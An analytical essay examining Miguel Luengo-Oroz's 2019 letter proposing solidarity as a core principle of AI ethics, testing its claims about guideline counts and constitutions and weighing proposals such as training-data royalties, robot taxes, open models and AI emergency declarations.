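# Miguel Luengo-Oroz's case for solidarity as a core ethical principle of AI

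## The letter and the lists of AI principles it answered

Solidarity, as a principle for artificial intelligence (AI), is the idea that people should share the wealth AI creates and the burdens it imposes. Miguel Luengo-Oroz, a data scientist then working for the United Nations, made the case for it in *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI* (2019), a letter to the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. He was responding to AI ethics guidelines, the lists of principles that governments, companies, professional societies and campaigners had begun to issue for those who build or use AI. He pointed out that very few of these lists mentioned solidarity.

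Luengo-Oroz was chief data scientist at UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's innovation lab, and later its senior adviser on frontier technologies. According to the profile *Miguel Luengo-Oroz, Ph.D*, his teams worked on subjects including food security, refugees, hate speech and epidemics. He also founded and runs Spotlab, a social enterprise that uses AI to analyse medical images. His examples in the letter reflect both parts of that career, including doctors who teach a model to diagnose a disease and open models for managing pandemics.

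The letter went online on 18 October 2019 and fills one page of the journal's November issue. It is a piece of correspondence with nine references and no new data. Luengo-Oroz had a first draft in February 2019 and posted a longer version as a preprint in October. One page is too short for a full theory of solidarity, but the letter rests on two factual claims that a reader can check, one about AI guidelines and one about national constitutions.

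He defines solidarity as "the equal and just sharing of prosperity and burdens". He says societies should therefore redistribute the productivity gains from AI and make sure that it does not increase inequality or leave anyone behind. He suggests doing this through royalties for people whose data trained a system, taxes on robots or automation, openly released models, and international help for countries in an "AI emergency". He says solidarity also requires developers to assess the long-term implications of an AI system before they build and deploy it, and he wants them to weigh a model's benefits against its carbon footprint. With the same long-term view, he wants governments to extend human rights into digital life, ban lethal autonomous weapons, and perhaps hold back technologies such as facial recognition until their effects are clear.

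### Eighty-four guidelines

Luengo-Oroz based his picture of the field on a review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), published earlier that year in the same journal as his letter. They collected 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 of them and government agencies 18, while universities, international bodies, charities and professional societies had issued most of the rest. Twenty came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, but no African or South American country had its own document in the collection. The reviewers also noted the already common suspicion that some companies published principles to keep regulators away.

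Guidelines of this kind are not in scholarly databases, so Jobin and colleagues searched elsewhere. They checked four web pages that list AI ethics resources (27 documents), then Google results (28 more), then the references in those documents (17), and they monitored new releases until 23 April 2019 (12). They read documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. One researcher then tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers sorted these 1,180 tags into categories and arrived at eleven principles.

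| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | equality, inclusion, non-discrimination, access and distribution |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, precaution, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
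| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | benefits, well-being, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | solidarity, social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but the top five each appear in more than half. Solidarity comes last. Jobin and colleagues had already suggested that mainstream AI ethics might be overlooking solidarity and sustainability, and they recommended that future guidelines give both more attention. The dates suggest that Luengo-Oroz did not get the idea from them, though. He wrote his draft in February, before their search ended, so he seems to have added the count to support an argument he already had.

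The reviewers cite six documents when discussing solidarity, which matches their count. Most of the material they cite concerns work and welfare. UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, and the government of South Korea called for a strong social safety net. A Finnish ministry wanted the benefits of AI redistributed to protect social cohesion. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI asked for respect towards vulnerable people and groups. Another advisory body to the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, warned that data practices focused on the individual could feed a "radical individualism". The sixth document, from Women Leading in AI, dealt with the labour market.

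None of the six issuers is a company, although companies produced more of the 84 documents than any other kind of issuer. The sample is small for inferring motives, but the absence of companies is what one would expect if solidarity means redistribution. A company that lists redistribution among its principles is promising to give up some of its own gains, which is a bigger sacrifice than promising transparency or privacy.

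### How the count depends on the coding

Two researchers classed six of the 84 documents under solidarity, a heading narrower than Luengo-Oroz's definition. They counted the terms "solidarity", "social security" and "cohesion" there. They put "access and distribution" under justice, and discussed under beneficence the demands that everybody should benefit from AI. A document could therefore ask for the sharing that Luengo-Oroz had in mind without being counted under solidarity.

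The Asilomar AI Principles, drawn up in January 2017 at a conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, are a clear case. Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good?!*, quotes their "Shared Prosperity" principle, under which the economic prosperity that AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Nearly three years later, Luengo-Oroz used almost the same wording in his first demand, for "sharing the prosperity created by AI". Yet Jobin and colleagues cite Asilomar under beneficence and not under solidarity. Berendt objects that "broadly" leaves open who gets how much. Luengo-Oroz is more definite, asking for redistribution mechanisms and a check on inequality, but this is a difference of degree, which the reviewers could not record with their categories.

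Two other omissions are harder to explain, because the word "solidarity" is prominent in both documents. One is the Montreal Declaration, which is not among the six, although Luengo-Oroz cites it in the letter for its principle about maintaining bonds of solidarity among people. The likely reason is that the declaration went through drafts, and Jobin and colleagues may well have coded an early one. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, worked from the text as it stood in May 2018, during a public consultation, and found no defence of solidarity in it. They quoted its concern for "all sentient creatures", and Jobin and colleagues quote the same three words from Montreal.

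The other omission is *AI4People*, a European expert framework that is also among the 84. Floridi and colleagues condensed 47 principles from six sets into five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability (whether people can understand an AI system and hold someone accountable for it). Their section on justice, titled "Promoting Prosperity and Preserving Solidarity", places Asilomar's shared prosperity next to the European Group on Ethics' defence of social insurance and healthcare, which they call unique among the six sets. They also recommend a "solidarity mechanism" for severe risks in industries that rely heavily on AI. Effy Vayena co-wrote both this framework and the review that leaves it out of the solidarity column, so she knew the text. The reviewers presumably read solidarity there as part of justice.

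Restoring Montreal and *AI4People* raises the count from six to eight, and counting by Luengo-Oroz's definition raises it further. In their passages on justice and beneficence, Jobin and colleagues cite eleven documents for fair access to AI's benefits, attention to how those benefits are distributed, or the demand that AI be shared. Seven of the eleven are not among the six originally counted for solidarity and, unlike those six, they include one from a large company, Microsoft. Adding these seven and Asilomar to the eight gives at least sixteen documents, or about one in five. This minimum leaves out documents whose issuers say only that AI should benefit "everyone" or "humanity".

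So the letter understates how often earlier guidelines included a call for sharing, by a factor of two or three. Its complaint is still valid, because four fifths of the documents are not included even in the wider count. The 68 documents under justice and fairness do not change that, since most of what the reviewers found there concerns biased or discriminatory systems, not the distribution of wealth.

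The figure also bears on only half of what Luengo-Oroz proposed. An assessment of long-term effects before deployment would fall under "precaution" or "prevention", which the reviewers counted as non-maleficence, and his worry about carbon emissions would fall under sustainability. The reviewers found non-maleficence in 60 documents and sustainability in 14. Many of the 60 deal with hacking or bodily injury and contain little about the long term, but a low count for solidarity cannot show that the documents lacked foresight.

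Another review from the same year, Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), compared 22 guidelines. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, privacy and fairness each appear in 82% of the documents, accountability in 77%, transparency in 73%, and "solidarity, inclusion, social cohesion" in 50%. The 50% amounts to eleven documents, nearly twice as many as Jobin and colleagues found in a collection almost four times the size.

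Two choices explain much of the gap. Hagendorff put inclusion in the same category as solidarity, whereas Jobin and colleagues counted it under justice. Inclusion is a common demand in AI guidelines and can mean as little as having a diverse design team. Hagendorff also looked for recent texts with international reach that dealt with AI ethics in general, and he admitted corporate principles only if media coverage had made them well known. This excluded most company documents, the group in which Jobin and colleagues found no mention of solidarity. His 50% is therefore weak evidence that guidelines asked for shared prosperity and better evidence that solidarity has no settled place in these classifications, so anyone who quotes a count should say which terms it includes.

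### Solidarity in constitutions

To show that the omission was surprising, Luengo-Oroz wrote that solidarity is a fundamental value of peaceful societies, "present in more than 30% of world's constitutions", and that the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights is founded on it. He cited a 2018 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* by the data scientist Alex Rutherford and others for the percentage. Rutherford, Lupu and colleagues (2016) had circulated the work as a preprint, *Inferring Mechanisms for Global Constitutional Progress*.

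They studied how legal provisions spread from one constitution to another. They compared the texts of 194 current constitutions and followed 234 yes-or-no provisions through constitutional history, to see whether countries adopt a provision because of when they write their constitutions, because of their colonial and legal family, or because they already have related provisions. Solidarity is one of the 234 provisions, and the preprint gives no percentage for it. So the study did not set out to establish the 30% figure, which would mean at least 59 of the 194 constitutions.

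The exact percentage matters less than what is being counted. The Comparative Constitutions Project, a dataset that codes the content of the world's constitutions, records whether a constitution refers to "fraternity" or "solidarity". Either word is enough for a yes, so a constitution that recites the motto "liberty, equality, fraternity" would count. Such references often appear in the preamble as a motivation for the constitution, according to the notes on *Reference to fraternity/solidarity*, a page on Constitute, the website that publishes these texts. Rutherford and colleagues also found a weak sign that the reference is tied somewhat more closely to the period in which a country writes its constitution than to the country's legal family.

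Luengo-Oroz can fairly say that solidarity is a familiar public value and that its near absence from AI guidelines is therefore odd. But his count of constitutions does not show that a third of the world's states recognise a duty to share prosperity and burdens, which is what he means by solidarity in his letter, because a preamble can praise fraternity without obliging anyone to redistribute anything. The comparison is also a little uneven, since he counts a constitution if either of two words appears anywhere in it but applies a stricter test to AI guidelines.

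### What the preprint had and the printed letter lacks

In the preprint, Luengo-Oroz gave a higher share of constitutions, "more than one third", which would be at least 65 of the 194. He also wrote that guidelines "almost never" include solidarity, but in the printed letter this became the milder claim that few of them consider it "upfront". Both changes bring the text closer to what its sources support.

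The preprint also gives a purpose for assessing long-term implications in advance, which is that no group of people should become "irrelevant" because of AI. The printed letter keeps the demand for assessment but omits this purpose, which weakens the argument. Irrelevance is a different harm from poverty, because people could receive a share of AI's proceeds and still find that nobody needs their work or judgement. Concern about irrelevance explains why the same principle should cover both redistribution and foresight. Without it, a reader of the printed letter has to guess why assessing carbon emissions or facial recognition counts as solidarity and not simply as prudence.

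The printed letter also leaves out the phrase "humanity-centric". Guidelines of the time commonly asked for "human-centric" AI, and in the preprint Luengo-Oroz wanted to go further and consider humanity together. He still called for "humanity centric AI" in an interview with Ashoka, an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs and had made him a fellow, and said that one must consider what AI means for humanity as a whole, now and in the future. "I call that solidarity," he added, and then repeated the letter's two demands, to redistribute productivity gains and to assess long-term effects.

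## What solidarity means and whether it adds anything to fairness

In the preprint of his letter, *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of Artificial Intelligence*, Luengo-Oroz (2019) explained why he thought AI needed a principle about humanity as a whole. This explanation contained his main reason for thinking that existing lists of AI principles were not enough, but he cut it from the printed version, *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI*, and kept only a passing phrase, "Beyond trustworthy AI".

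### Why trustworthy AI might not be enough

In the preprint, trustworthy AI means AI that works as it should. Luengo-Oroz observes that the OECD and companies such as IBM present their ethical principles as building blocks for trustworthy AI, and that these principles often include fairness, explainability, accountability and human control. He argues that a system could have all of these and still "amplify and scale questionable decisions" that people make. It could aim a weapon that kills civilians, predict a deadly cancer for an insurer that then turns the patient away, automate the jobs of millions, or steer people's votes. He concludes that AI needs a further principle and proposes solidarity.

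The argument depends on what "works as it should" means. If it means only that a system does what its owner wants, the examples are sound, but most guidelines require more. If it includes the guidelines' ethical principles, a weapon that kills civilians is not trustworthy, because it breaches the principle of avoiding harm, and neither is a system that manipulates voters, because it breaches the principle of autonomy. Luengo-Oroz calls *AI4People* probably the most humanistic approach so far, but he is a little unfair to it when he reduces its broad principle of justice to "be fair".

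The insurer is a better example. Suppose 1,000 people share the cost of cancer treatment, and ten of them will need it, at $100,000 each. If nobody knows which ten, everyone pays $1,000. If a model identifies the ten with certainty, the insurer can refuse them or charge each the full $100,000, and the other 990 no longer need cover. Even if the model has no racial bias, its accuracy removes the reason to share the cost, because people will share a risk voluntarily only while they do not know who will be affected.

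Yet fairness can cover this case too. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on choosing metrics for AI impact assessments, describes two rules for insurance. Under "risk solidarity", members of a group share risks equally, so the ten patients would stay insured at $1,000. Under "chance solidarity", the usual rule for car insurance, people pay according to their predicted risk and share only the risk that can't be predicted. The paper presents risk solidarity as a conception of fairness, so anyone who accepts it already has grounds to object to the insurer.

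Similarly, a company that automates all its call-centre jobs discriminates against none of the staff, so it would pass a test for bias. But who should bear the loss is a standard question of distributive justice, the theory of how a society should divide benefits and burdens.

Luengo-Oroz's comparisons with nuclear and genetic technology support a different point, that judging trustworthiness system by system can miss harms that arise only from the total. He writes that trustworthy nuclear technology still requires a non-proliferation treaty, and that trustworthy gene editing still requires humanity to decide about altering the human genome. A reliable warhead does not make the world safer, because the danger depends on how many states have one. Similarly, an auditor could approve a thousand automated systems one at a time and miss that together they remove most of the jobs in a region. This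 is the best version of his argument, but it supports deciding collectively, not yet sharing equally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, is a collective decision that accepts five nuclear-armed states and forbids its other members to acquire the weapons.

### The fear of irrelevance

Of these cumulative harms, Luengo-Oroz worried most about people becoming irrelevant. He took the idea from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who suggested in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) that the struggle against irrelevance might be people's main one this century. AI could create an "unworking" class, much as industrialisation created a working class. Luengo-Oroz added that this could happen because a developer with enough data on how people do a task can train a model to do it for almost nothing. In a winner-takes-all market, one company may then collect most of the proceeds.

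This is a forecast, and the preprint has no estimate of how many people would lose their work or how soon. The mechanism also combines irrelevance with monopoly, though the first is possible without the second. If many companies offered the same cheap model, competition would lower prices and pass much of the gain to customers, but the displaced workers would still have lost their jobs.

Solidarity may not be the right name for what people would lack if they became irrelevant. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) propose a method for building the values of the EU Charter into AI systems, and they discuss this harm under dignity. They borrow the idea that making people superfluous, by refusing to acknowledge what they contribute or could contribute, violates their dignity, and give automation as an example.

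According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* (2023), the French prime minister Léon Bourgeois argued in the 1890s that everyone owes a debt to everyone else, because nobody prospers alone where labour is divided. He thought citizens should repay it through public education and insurance against unemployment, sickness and old age. If Harari is right, this argument is weakest just when people need it, since the owners of AI would no longer depend on the labour of the people it replaced. Part of the debt would remain, because Bourgeois also counted what people owe for past contributions, and a model trained on the work of doctors or writers depends on such contributions. They therefore give royalties for training data a firmer basis than mutual need does.

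### Other meanings of solidarity

Bourgeois uses the word "solidarity" much as Luengo-Oroz does, but others mean something quite different by it. Suppose a company replaces the staff of its care homes with robots, and the government taxes the company to pay the workers their old wages for life. This would meet Luengo-Oroz's definition except for his concern about irrelevance, since the company shares its gains and the workers do not bear the burden alone.

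Many of the philosophers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy would not call this solidarity. They describe solidarity as a relation among people who identify with one another through a role, an experience or a cause, and who will set aside narrow self-interest to help each other. On one such account, it is a form of collective action against shared adversity. The care workers would show solidarity by striking together, but a company can pay a compulsory tax without identifying with anyone. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) adopts a definition of this kind, with Black Lives Matter and #MeToo as examples, though it cites Luengo-Oroz's letter on the neglect of solidarity.

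In bioethics, Prainsack and Buyx's *What is Solidarity?* (2017) defines solidarity as "enacted commitments to accept costs to assist others" in whom people recognise a relevant similarity. The similarity can be as slight as that between two air passengers about to miss the same connection, an example from their earlier report for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *Solidarity* (2011). That report describes three tiers of solidarity: help between individuals, shared practices within a group, and contracts or laws such as those of a welfare state. A tax for the care workers would belong to the third tier. According to the report, this tier arises only where the first two already exist, although those may later weaken or disappear. If that is right, the "global safety net" that Luengo-Oroz wants would require people worldwide to be willing to accept such costs for strangers, and he does not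 explain where that willingness would come from.

The Montréal Declaration would condemn the care homes for another reason. Its solidarity principle concerns bonds among people and generations, and one clause opposes using AI to replace people in duties that require good human relationships. Compensating the workers would not resolve this objection, because the residents would still have lost the company of human carers. One other clause calls for a more equitable distribution of risks, but the declaration treats most of what Luengo-Oroz calls solidarity as equity, including economic benefits for all, openly shared algorithms, and the recognition of users' digital activity as labour.

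His definition is closest to the *Solidarity* title of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers social security after the loss of a job, health care and environmental protection, but the Charter does more to protect people from hardship than to give them a share of new wealth. It also gives workers rights to information, consultation and collective bargaining, so the care workers could object that nobody consulted them. Luengo-Oroz's definition doesn't address whether people have a say, only what they receive.

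### Is it only justice under another name?

The comparison exposes the main objection to his principle, that distributive justice already covers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this objection to solidarity in general and replies that solidarity is distinctive because people join together to overcome an obstacle and choose their fellows by a common cause. Luengo-Oroz cannot give that reply because his definition mentions no cause or bond. His wording, "the equal and just sharing of prosperity and burdens," would serve quite well as a definition of distributive justice.

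Luengo-Oroz does gain something by leaving out the bond. Solidarity in the usual sense favours insiders, and some philosophers hold that it can never extend to everyone. The citizens of a country with rich AI companies could show complete solidarity with one another and share nothing abroad. Luengo-Oroz rules this out by calling for sharing "among humans", but a principle that covers everybody equally is hard to tell apart from justice.

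Whether solidarity adds anything to fairness depends on what fairness means. Naudts and Vedder, in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish procedural conceptions from substantive ones, which concern what people end up with. Solidarity adds a great deal to a guideline that requires only unbiased procedures, but very little to one that already requires a fair distribution of wealth. What procedural fairness leaves out can also be described as justice, as in Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness*, which asks who owns AI's infrastructure, who controls the data and who captures the value.

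Solidarity may add a motive to fairness. Rudschies (2023) identified five elements as the common core of solidarity's many definitions: a relationship between people, something that connects them, their awareness of the connection, a source of motivation, and a duty to one another. She argues that the motivation comes from mutual recognition, meaning that people respect each other's rights and value each other's contributions. The duty includes sharing benefits and burdens justly, with the better-off carrying more of the burdens.

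Rudschies then asked whether engineers could use this account to design AI, and concluded that the first three elements cause problems. A machine cannot be in solidarity with anyone, so the relationship must hold between the people who make, use or are exposed to it. Engineers cannot be certain who those people are, because others may later use the system for something else. Engineers may also feel no connection to the people affected, especially under commercial pressure, and those people may feel no solidarity with the engineers. Solidarity also gives engineers no end state to optimise for. Rudschies therefore treats it as a lens for examining design decisions, not as a rule to implement. Engineers who use it this way should check that a system respects human rights, leaves people free to pursue their own goals, and distributes harms and benefits justly.

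Those three checks are familiar from theories of rights and justice, so the distinctive part of her account is the part that engineers cannot apply. She still thinks solidarity is a useful lens because people who see themselves as members of a community may be more willing to give something up for it. Her evidence for this psychological claim is modest. In one study she cites, engineers took privacy seriously only after testing a product on their own data. This suggests that experience can change what engineers care about, but the risk they experienced was to themselves.

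### Skin cancer and the choice of whom to compare

If solidarity is a separate principle, it should sometimes recommend something that fairness forbids. Brusseau (2021), in *Using Edge Cases to Disentangle Fairness and Solidarity in AI Ethics*, looks for such a case. He follows Aristotle in defining fairness as treating equals equally and unequals unequally, in proportion to their difference. Solidarity means leaving no one behind, which in practice means giving the most to those who have least. A lottery for scarce treatment is fair because every patient has the same chance, but it fails solidarity because the losers go untreated.

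Brusseau's main case is exAID, a German tool that explains in medical language why a neural network has rated a skin lesion as probably cancerous. The network works better on lighter skin, where skin cancer is also more common. Brusseau concludes that the imbalance is fair because people at greater risk get more protection. Developers guided by fairness would collect images in proportion to risk, while those guided by solidarity would collect more images of darker skin, perhaps until all skin types were equally represented, even if patients as a whole did worse.

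He contrasts this with a Danish system that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest and works best for Danish speakers. The language callers speak doesn't affect their hearts, so they are equals, and fairness and solidarity both favour training the system on more languages.

But the skin-cancer case resembles the Danish one more than Brusseau allows. Suppose that 100 lighter-skinned and five darker-skinned patients have melanoma. A tool that finds 80% of cases in both groups helps 80 lighter-skinned and four darker-skinned patients, so its benefits already follow the difference in risk. If it finds a smaller share of the darker-skinned cases, it adds an inequality that risk does not justify. Two people with melanoma are equals in Aristotle's sense, whatever their skin colour, so detecting the disease less reliably in one group violates fairness as well as solidarity.

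The same goes for his reading of the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. Its developer, Northpointe, gave equal scores to black and white defendants who were equally likely to reoffend, and Brusseau calls this fairness. He attributes solidarity to the news organisation ProPublica, which objected that the errors fell more heavily on black defendants who would not have reoffended. But defendants who would not reoffend are equals too, so both sides can appeal to equal treatment while disagreeing about whom to compare. This casts doubt on Brusseau's conclusion that fairness and solidarity have no common ground and that no reasoning could justify choosing one over the other.

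### Release now or hold back?

Luengo-Oroz's definition can conflict with itself, because equal sharing is not always just. Suppose that AI brings two households $100,000 to share but costs one of them a $60,000 salary. Equal shares of $50,000 would leave the household that lost the salary $10,000 poorer and the other $50,000 richer. Giving the first household $80,000 and the other $20,000 would leave both $20,000 better off, which seems more just. He also asks that AI "not increase inequality" and that nobody be "left behind", and these demands conflict whenever a system helps everyone but helps some people more.

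A hypothetical medical case shows the conflict. Two groups of patients, A and B, each have 1,000 cases of a cancer a year, and doctors detect 70% of them. A new tool would raise detection to 95% in group A and 80% in group B. Another year of work would produce a version that detects 90% in both.

| | Cases missed per year, group A | Cases missed per year, group B |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 300 | 300 |
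| Present tool | 50 | 200 |
| Improved tool | 100 | 100 |

Fairness as strict equality favours holding the present tool back, since equally ill patients would have unequal chances. On Brusseau's reading, fairness could allow its release if the cancer were sufficiently more common in group A. Solidarity can also support either choice. If it means giving priority to the worst-off, doctors should use the tool at once, because it finds 100 more cancers a year in group B. Brusseau also describes a pure form of solidarity in which nobody uses a machine until it works equally well for everyone, though he admits this is impossible in practice. Here it would mean missing 350 more cancers a year, including 100 in group B, which the delay is supposed to help.

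Waiting looks better if release would end work on the improved version. Group B would lose 100 detections in the first year and gain 100 in every later year, so it would be ahead from the third year on. Across both groups, waiting would lose 350 detections in the first year and gain 50 in every later year, so it would take seven more years to make up the loss. Someone who gives priority to group B could therefore choose to wait when someone who counts all patients equally would not.

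However, developers can usually keep improving a tool that doctors already use, and in that case releasing it is better for both groups. Doctors could keep the present version for group A and switch group B to the improved one when it is ready. Someone would still have to pay for the extra work. Solidarity as Prainsack and Buyx define it has a clear role here, since patients in group A could accept higher fees to fund that work. A regulator could also make approval conditional on a deadline for closing the gap, so that group B would not have to rely on group A's goodwill.

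## The proposals for sharing AI's gains and burdens and for looking ahead

Luengo-Oroz's definition leaves hard choices like this one open, but he also proposes policies, some specific enough to test with numbers. He explained them further in his Ashoka interview, *AI, Solidarity and the Future of Humanity*.

### Royalties for training data

Luengo-Oroz wants people to be paid each time someone uses an AI system that learned from their data or actions. In the interview, he compared this to an artist earning something whenever a song is played. The people paid would include both the patients who supply data and the doctors who train the model.

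If hospitals used a diagnostic model a million times a year at $2 a use, a 10% royalty would raise $200,000 a year. If doctors had labelled 100,000 images to train the model, the royalty would pay $2 per image each year, and a doctor who had labelled 5,000 images would get $10,000 a year. Labelling that many images would take about 83 hours at a minute each.

For a text model with $10 billion in annual revenue and 10 trillion words of training text, the same rate would raise $1 billion a year. That is 5,000 times as much, but it comes to a hundredth of a cent per word, so the author of a 100,000-word book would earn $10 a year.

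The scheme also suits the first case better for practical reasons. The supplier of the diagnostic model knows which doctor labelled each image and can count diagnoses. The developer of the text model copied much of its text from the web, often without knowing who wrote it. Finding and paying each author could cost the developer more than $10. Paying by the word would also reward a page of advertising as much as a page of original research. Tracing one book's contribution to an answer is far harder than counting diagnoses. An author also has little to bargain with, because removing one book would barely change the model.

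Even in the diagnostic case, a company could avoid paying royalties by training a second model on the first one's diagnoses and saying that it had used no doctor's labels, so the contract would have to cover successor models. Royalties also depend on contribution rather than need. Doctors and published authors would collect them, while a call-centre worker who lost her job to a system trained on other people's calls would get nothing.

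In July 2026 a US judge approved the largest recent payment to authors, a $1.5 billion settlement with the AI company Anthropic, which had trained its Claude models on pirated books. According to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them. An earlier judge in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was legal but that acquiring them from pirate websites was not. The money therefore compensates for how Anthropic got the books and, unlike a royalty, won't grow with the use of Claude.

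The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, listed the first instalment, about 70% of each award, for late November. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) gives the amount as $2,203.56 per work, with half going to the author by default if the book was traditionally published. Some authors told NPR that the award was small compensation for a continuing threat (Veltman, 2026, *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*). Yet the book in the invented case would need 300 years of royalties to earn as much.

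Licences that pay by use are closer to what Luengo-Oroz had in mind. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which lets publishers of any size license their content for Yahoo's AI search engine. Yahoo pays a blanket fee that rises with revenue, though the collective would not disclose the amount (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). A publisher's share depends on how much of its content the search engine uses and whether the answer credits it, so an article used only to check a fact may earn less, according to Deck (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. Google has its own scheme, which Davies and Guaglione (2026) describe as "pay-per-value" in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*.

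These licences work because a search engine can record which article it fetched, much as a hospital can count diagnoses. They mostly pay for text that a system looks up when it answers, not for text used in training. Payment for training is becoming less common in these contracts, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Pachal (2026) argues in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that publishers deserve a fee for the whole library behind the answers, but concedes that how to measure its value is an open question.

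The text model's royalties would be small even at a higher rate. Guaglione reports an estimate by Mather Economics, a firm that analyses publishing, that collective licensing could pay publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. At 35%, the invented book would earn $35 a year. Its author might not receive all of that, because licence fees go to whoever holds the rights, an objection Rijo (2026) reports in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*.

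In the interview, Luengo-Oroz expected new businesses to pay contributors first, large companies to follow because customers preferred it, and regulation to come last. Yahoo's licence partly fits that forecast, but the largest payment required a lawsuit.

### Taxes on AI and robots

A government can avoid tracing individual contributions by collecting from AI companies as a group. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a discussion paper from a European digital policy organisation, proposes that any company selling access to AI models in the EU pay a percentage of its EU revenue into one fund. The rule would apply wherever the model was trained, so a company could not avoid it by moving abroad. Most of the money would go to creators and rightsholders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. A fixed part would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects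 and public broadcasters.

In return, rightsholders could no longer opt publicly available work out of training, as EU copyright law now allows. Only work behind a paywall or another barrier would stay outside the scheme. This would be a loss for authors who would rather refuse than be paid. Open Future has not set the percentage or the sizes of the shares. It developed the idea in consultation with AI developers, including the French company Mistral, which had called for a European content levy earlier in the year. The fund would pay people who make or preserve content, so supporting displaced workers would require a different tax.

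Luengo-Oroz discusses taxes on robots or automation in one sentence of *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI*. In the interview, he said that such taxes could address the loss of jobs, and that governments would have to tax the use of AI if a few corporations captured the gains.

The economic case for a robot tax starts with taxes on human labour. Suppose a worker costs her employer $50,000 a year, of which $10,000 is tax, and an untaxed machine does the same work for $45,000. The employer saves $5,000 by replacing her, although the machine costs $5,000 more than she takes home. The saving exists only because the government taxes her work and not the machine's. A $10,000 tax on the machine would remove the saving.

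If the machine costs only $20,000, the same tax raises $10,000 and the employer still automates. But a tax above $30,000 would keep the worker in a job that a machine could do for half her take-home pay, and society would lose the productivity gain that Luengo-Oroz wants to share. Economists therefore usually recommend letting companies choose the cheapest method and then taxing income, profits or consumption. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) find an exception: in their model of the US economy, it is best to tax robots until the workers who can no longer switch out of routine jobs have retired.

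Robots are also hard to define. A machine on an assembly line replaces a countable number of people, but an AI model may do a tenth of the work of each of a thousand clerks. A tax on the text that models generate, one of several options Anthropic suggested to governments in 2025, gives the tax authority something to count, but it charges as much for a joke as for a legal contract of the same length. If one company collects most of the proceeds, as Luengo-Oroz feared, a tax on unusually high profits fits better, because it takes the monopolist's gain without making AI more expensive to use. The robot tax still has political support. US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed one for large companies in October 2025.

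### Open models as public goods

Luengo-Oroz proposes sharing technology as well as money. He wants developers to release models and algorithms as digital public goods, "from climate models for smart agriculture, to pandemics management". He complains that most AI talent works on internet businesses and academic benchmarks, and he wants research to serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

The argument for open release is that a model is expensive to build but cheap to copy. If an epidemic forecasting model costs $5 million, 50 countries that each build their own spend $250 million. Sharing one model would leave most of that money for clinics. In a similar case in farming, India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 2025, using openly available weather models from Google and from Europe's joint forecasting centre. The ministry still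 had to adapt the models to India and deliver the forecasts. A country without computers, local data or agronomists gains less from a free model, and a large agricultural business may gain more than a smallholder.

The usual objection to letting anyone download a model is misuse, since users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back. How much this matters depends on what the model does. A program that predicts demand for hospital beds would be of little use to an attacker, but one that predicts which mutations make a virus more infectious could help someone design such a virus. Both are models for pandemic management, so a model's purpose is a poor guide to whether its developer should release it.

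Open release also conflicts with two of Luengo-Oroz's other ideas. The first is withdrawing a flawed model. In the interview he imagined someone discovering a bias in a model that hospitals everywhere use to read X-rays, and he pointed out how complex it would be to withdraw the model. If it were open, nobody would even have a list of the hospitals using it. The second is royalties, because a model can't be free if every use of it incurs a fee. Open Future has a sensible answer to the second conflict, which is to charge no levy for releasing an open-source model and have a company pay only when it sells access to the model.

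### AI emergencies and the Medicare breach

Luengo-Oroz wants an international procedure for declaring an AI emergency, modeled on the one for global health emergencies. Once an emergency is declared, other countries would help. His example is a country with a history of genocide where thousands of fake videos of ethnic violence spread on election day.

It matters who makes the declaration, because a government could call genuine footage of its own violence a deepfake and use the emergency to shut down the internet on election day. In health, the head of the World Health Organization decides after consulting an expert committee, but that can take days, and a false video can start a riot within hours. No international body can declare an emergency over AI. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but only to assess evidence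 and hold discussions.

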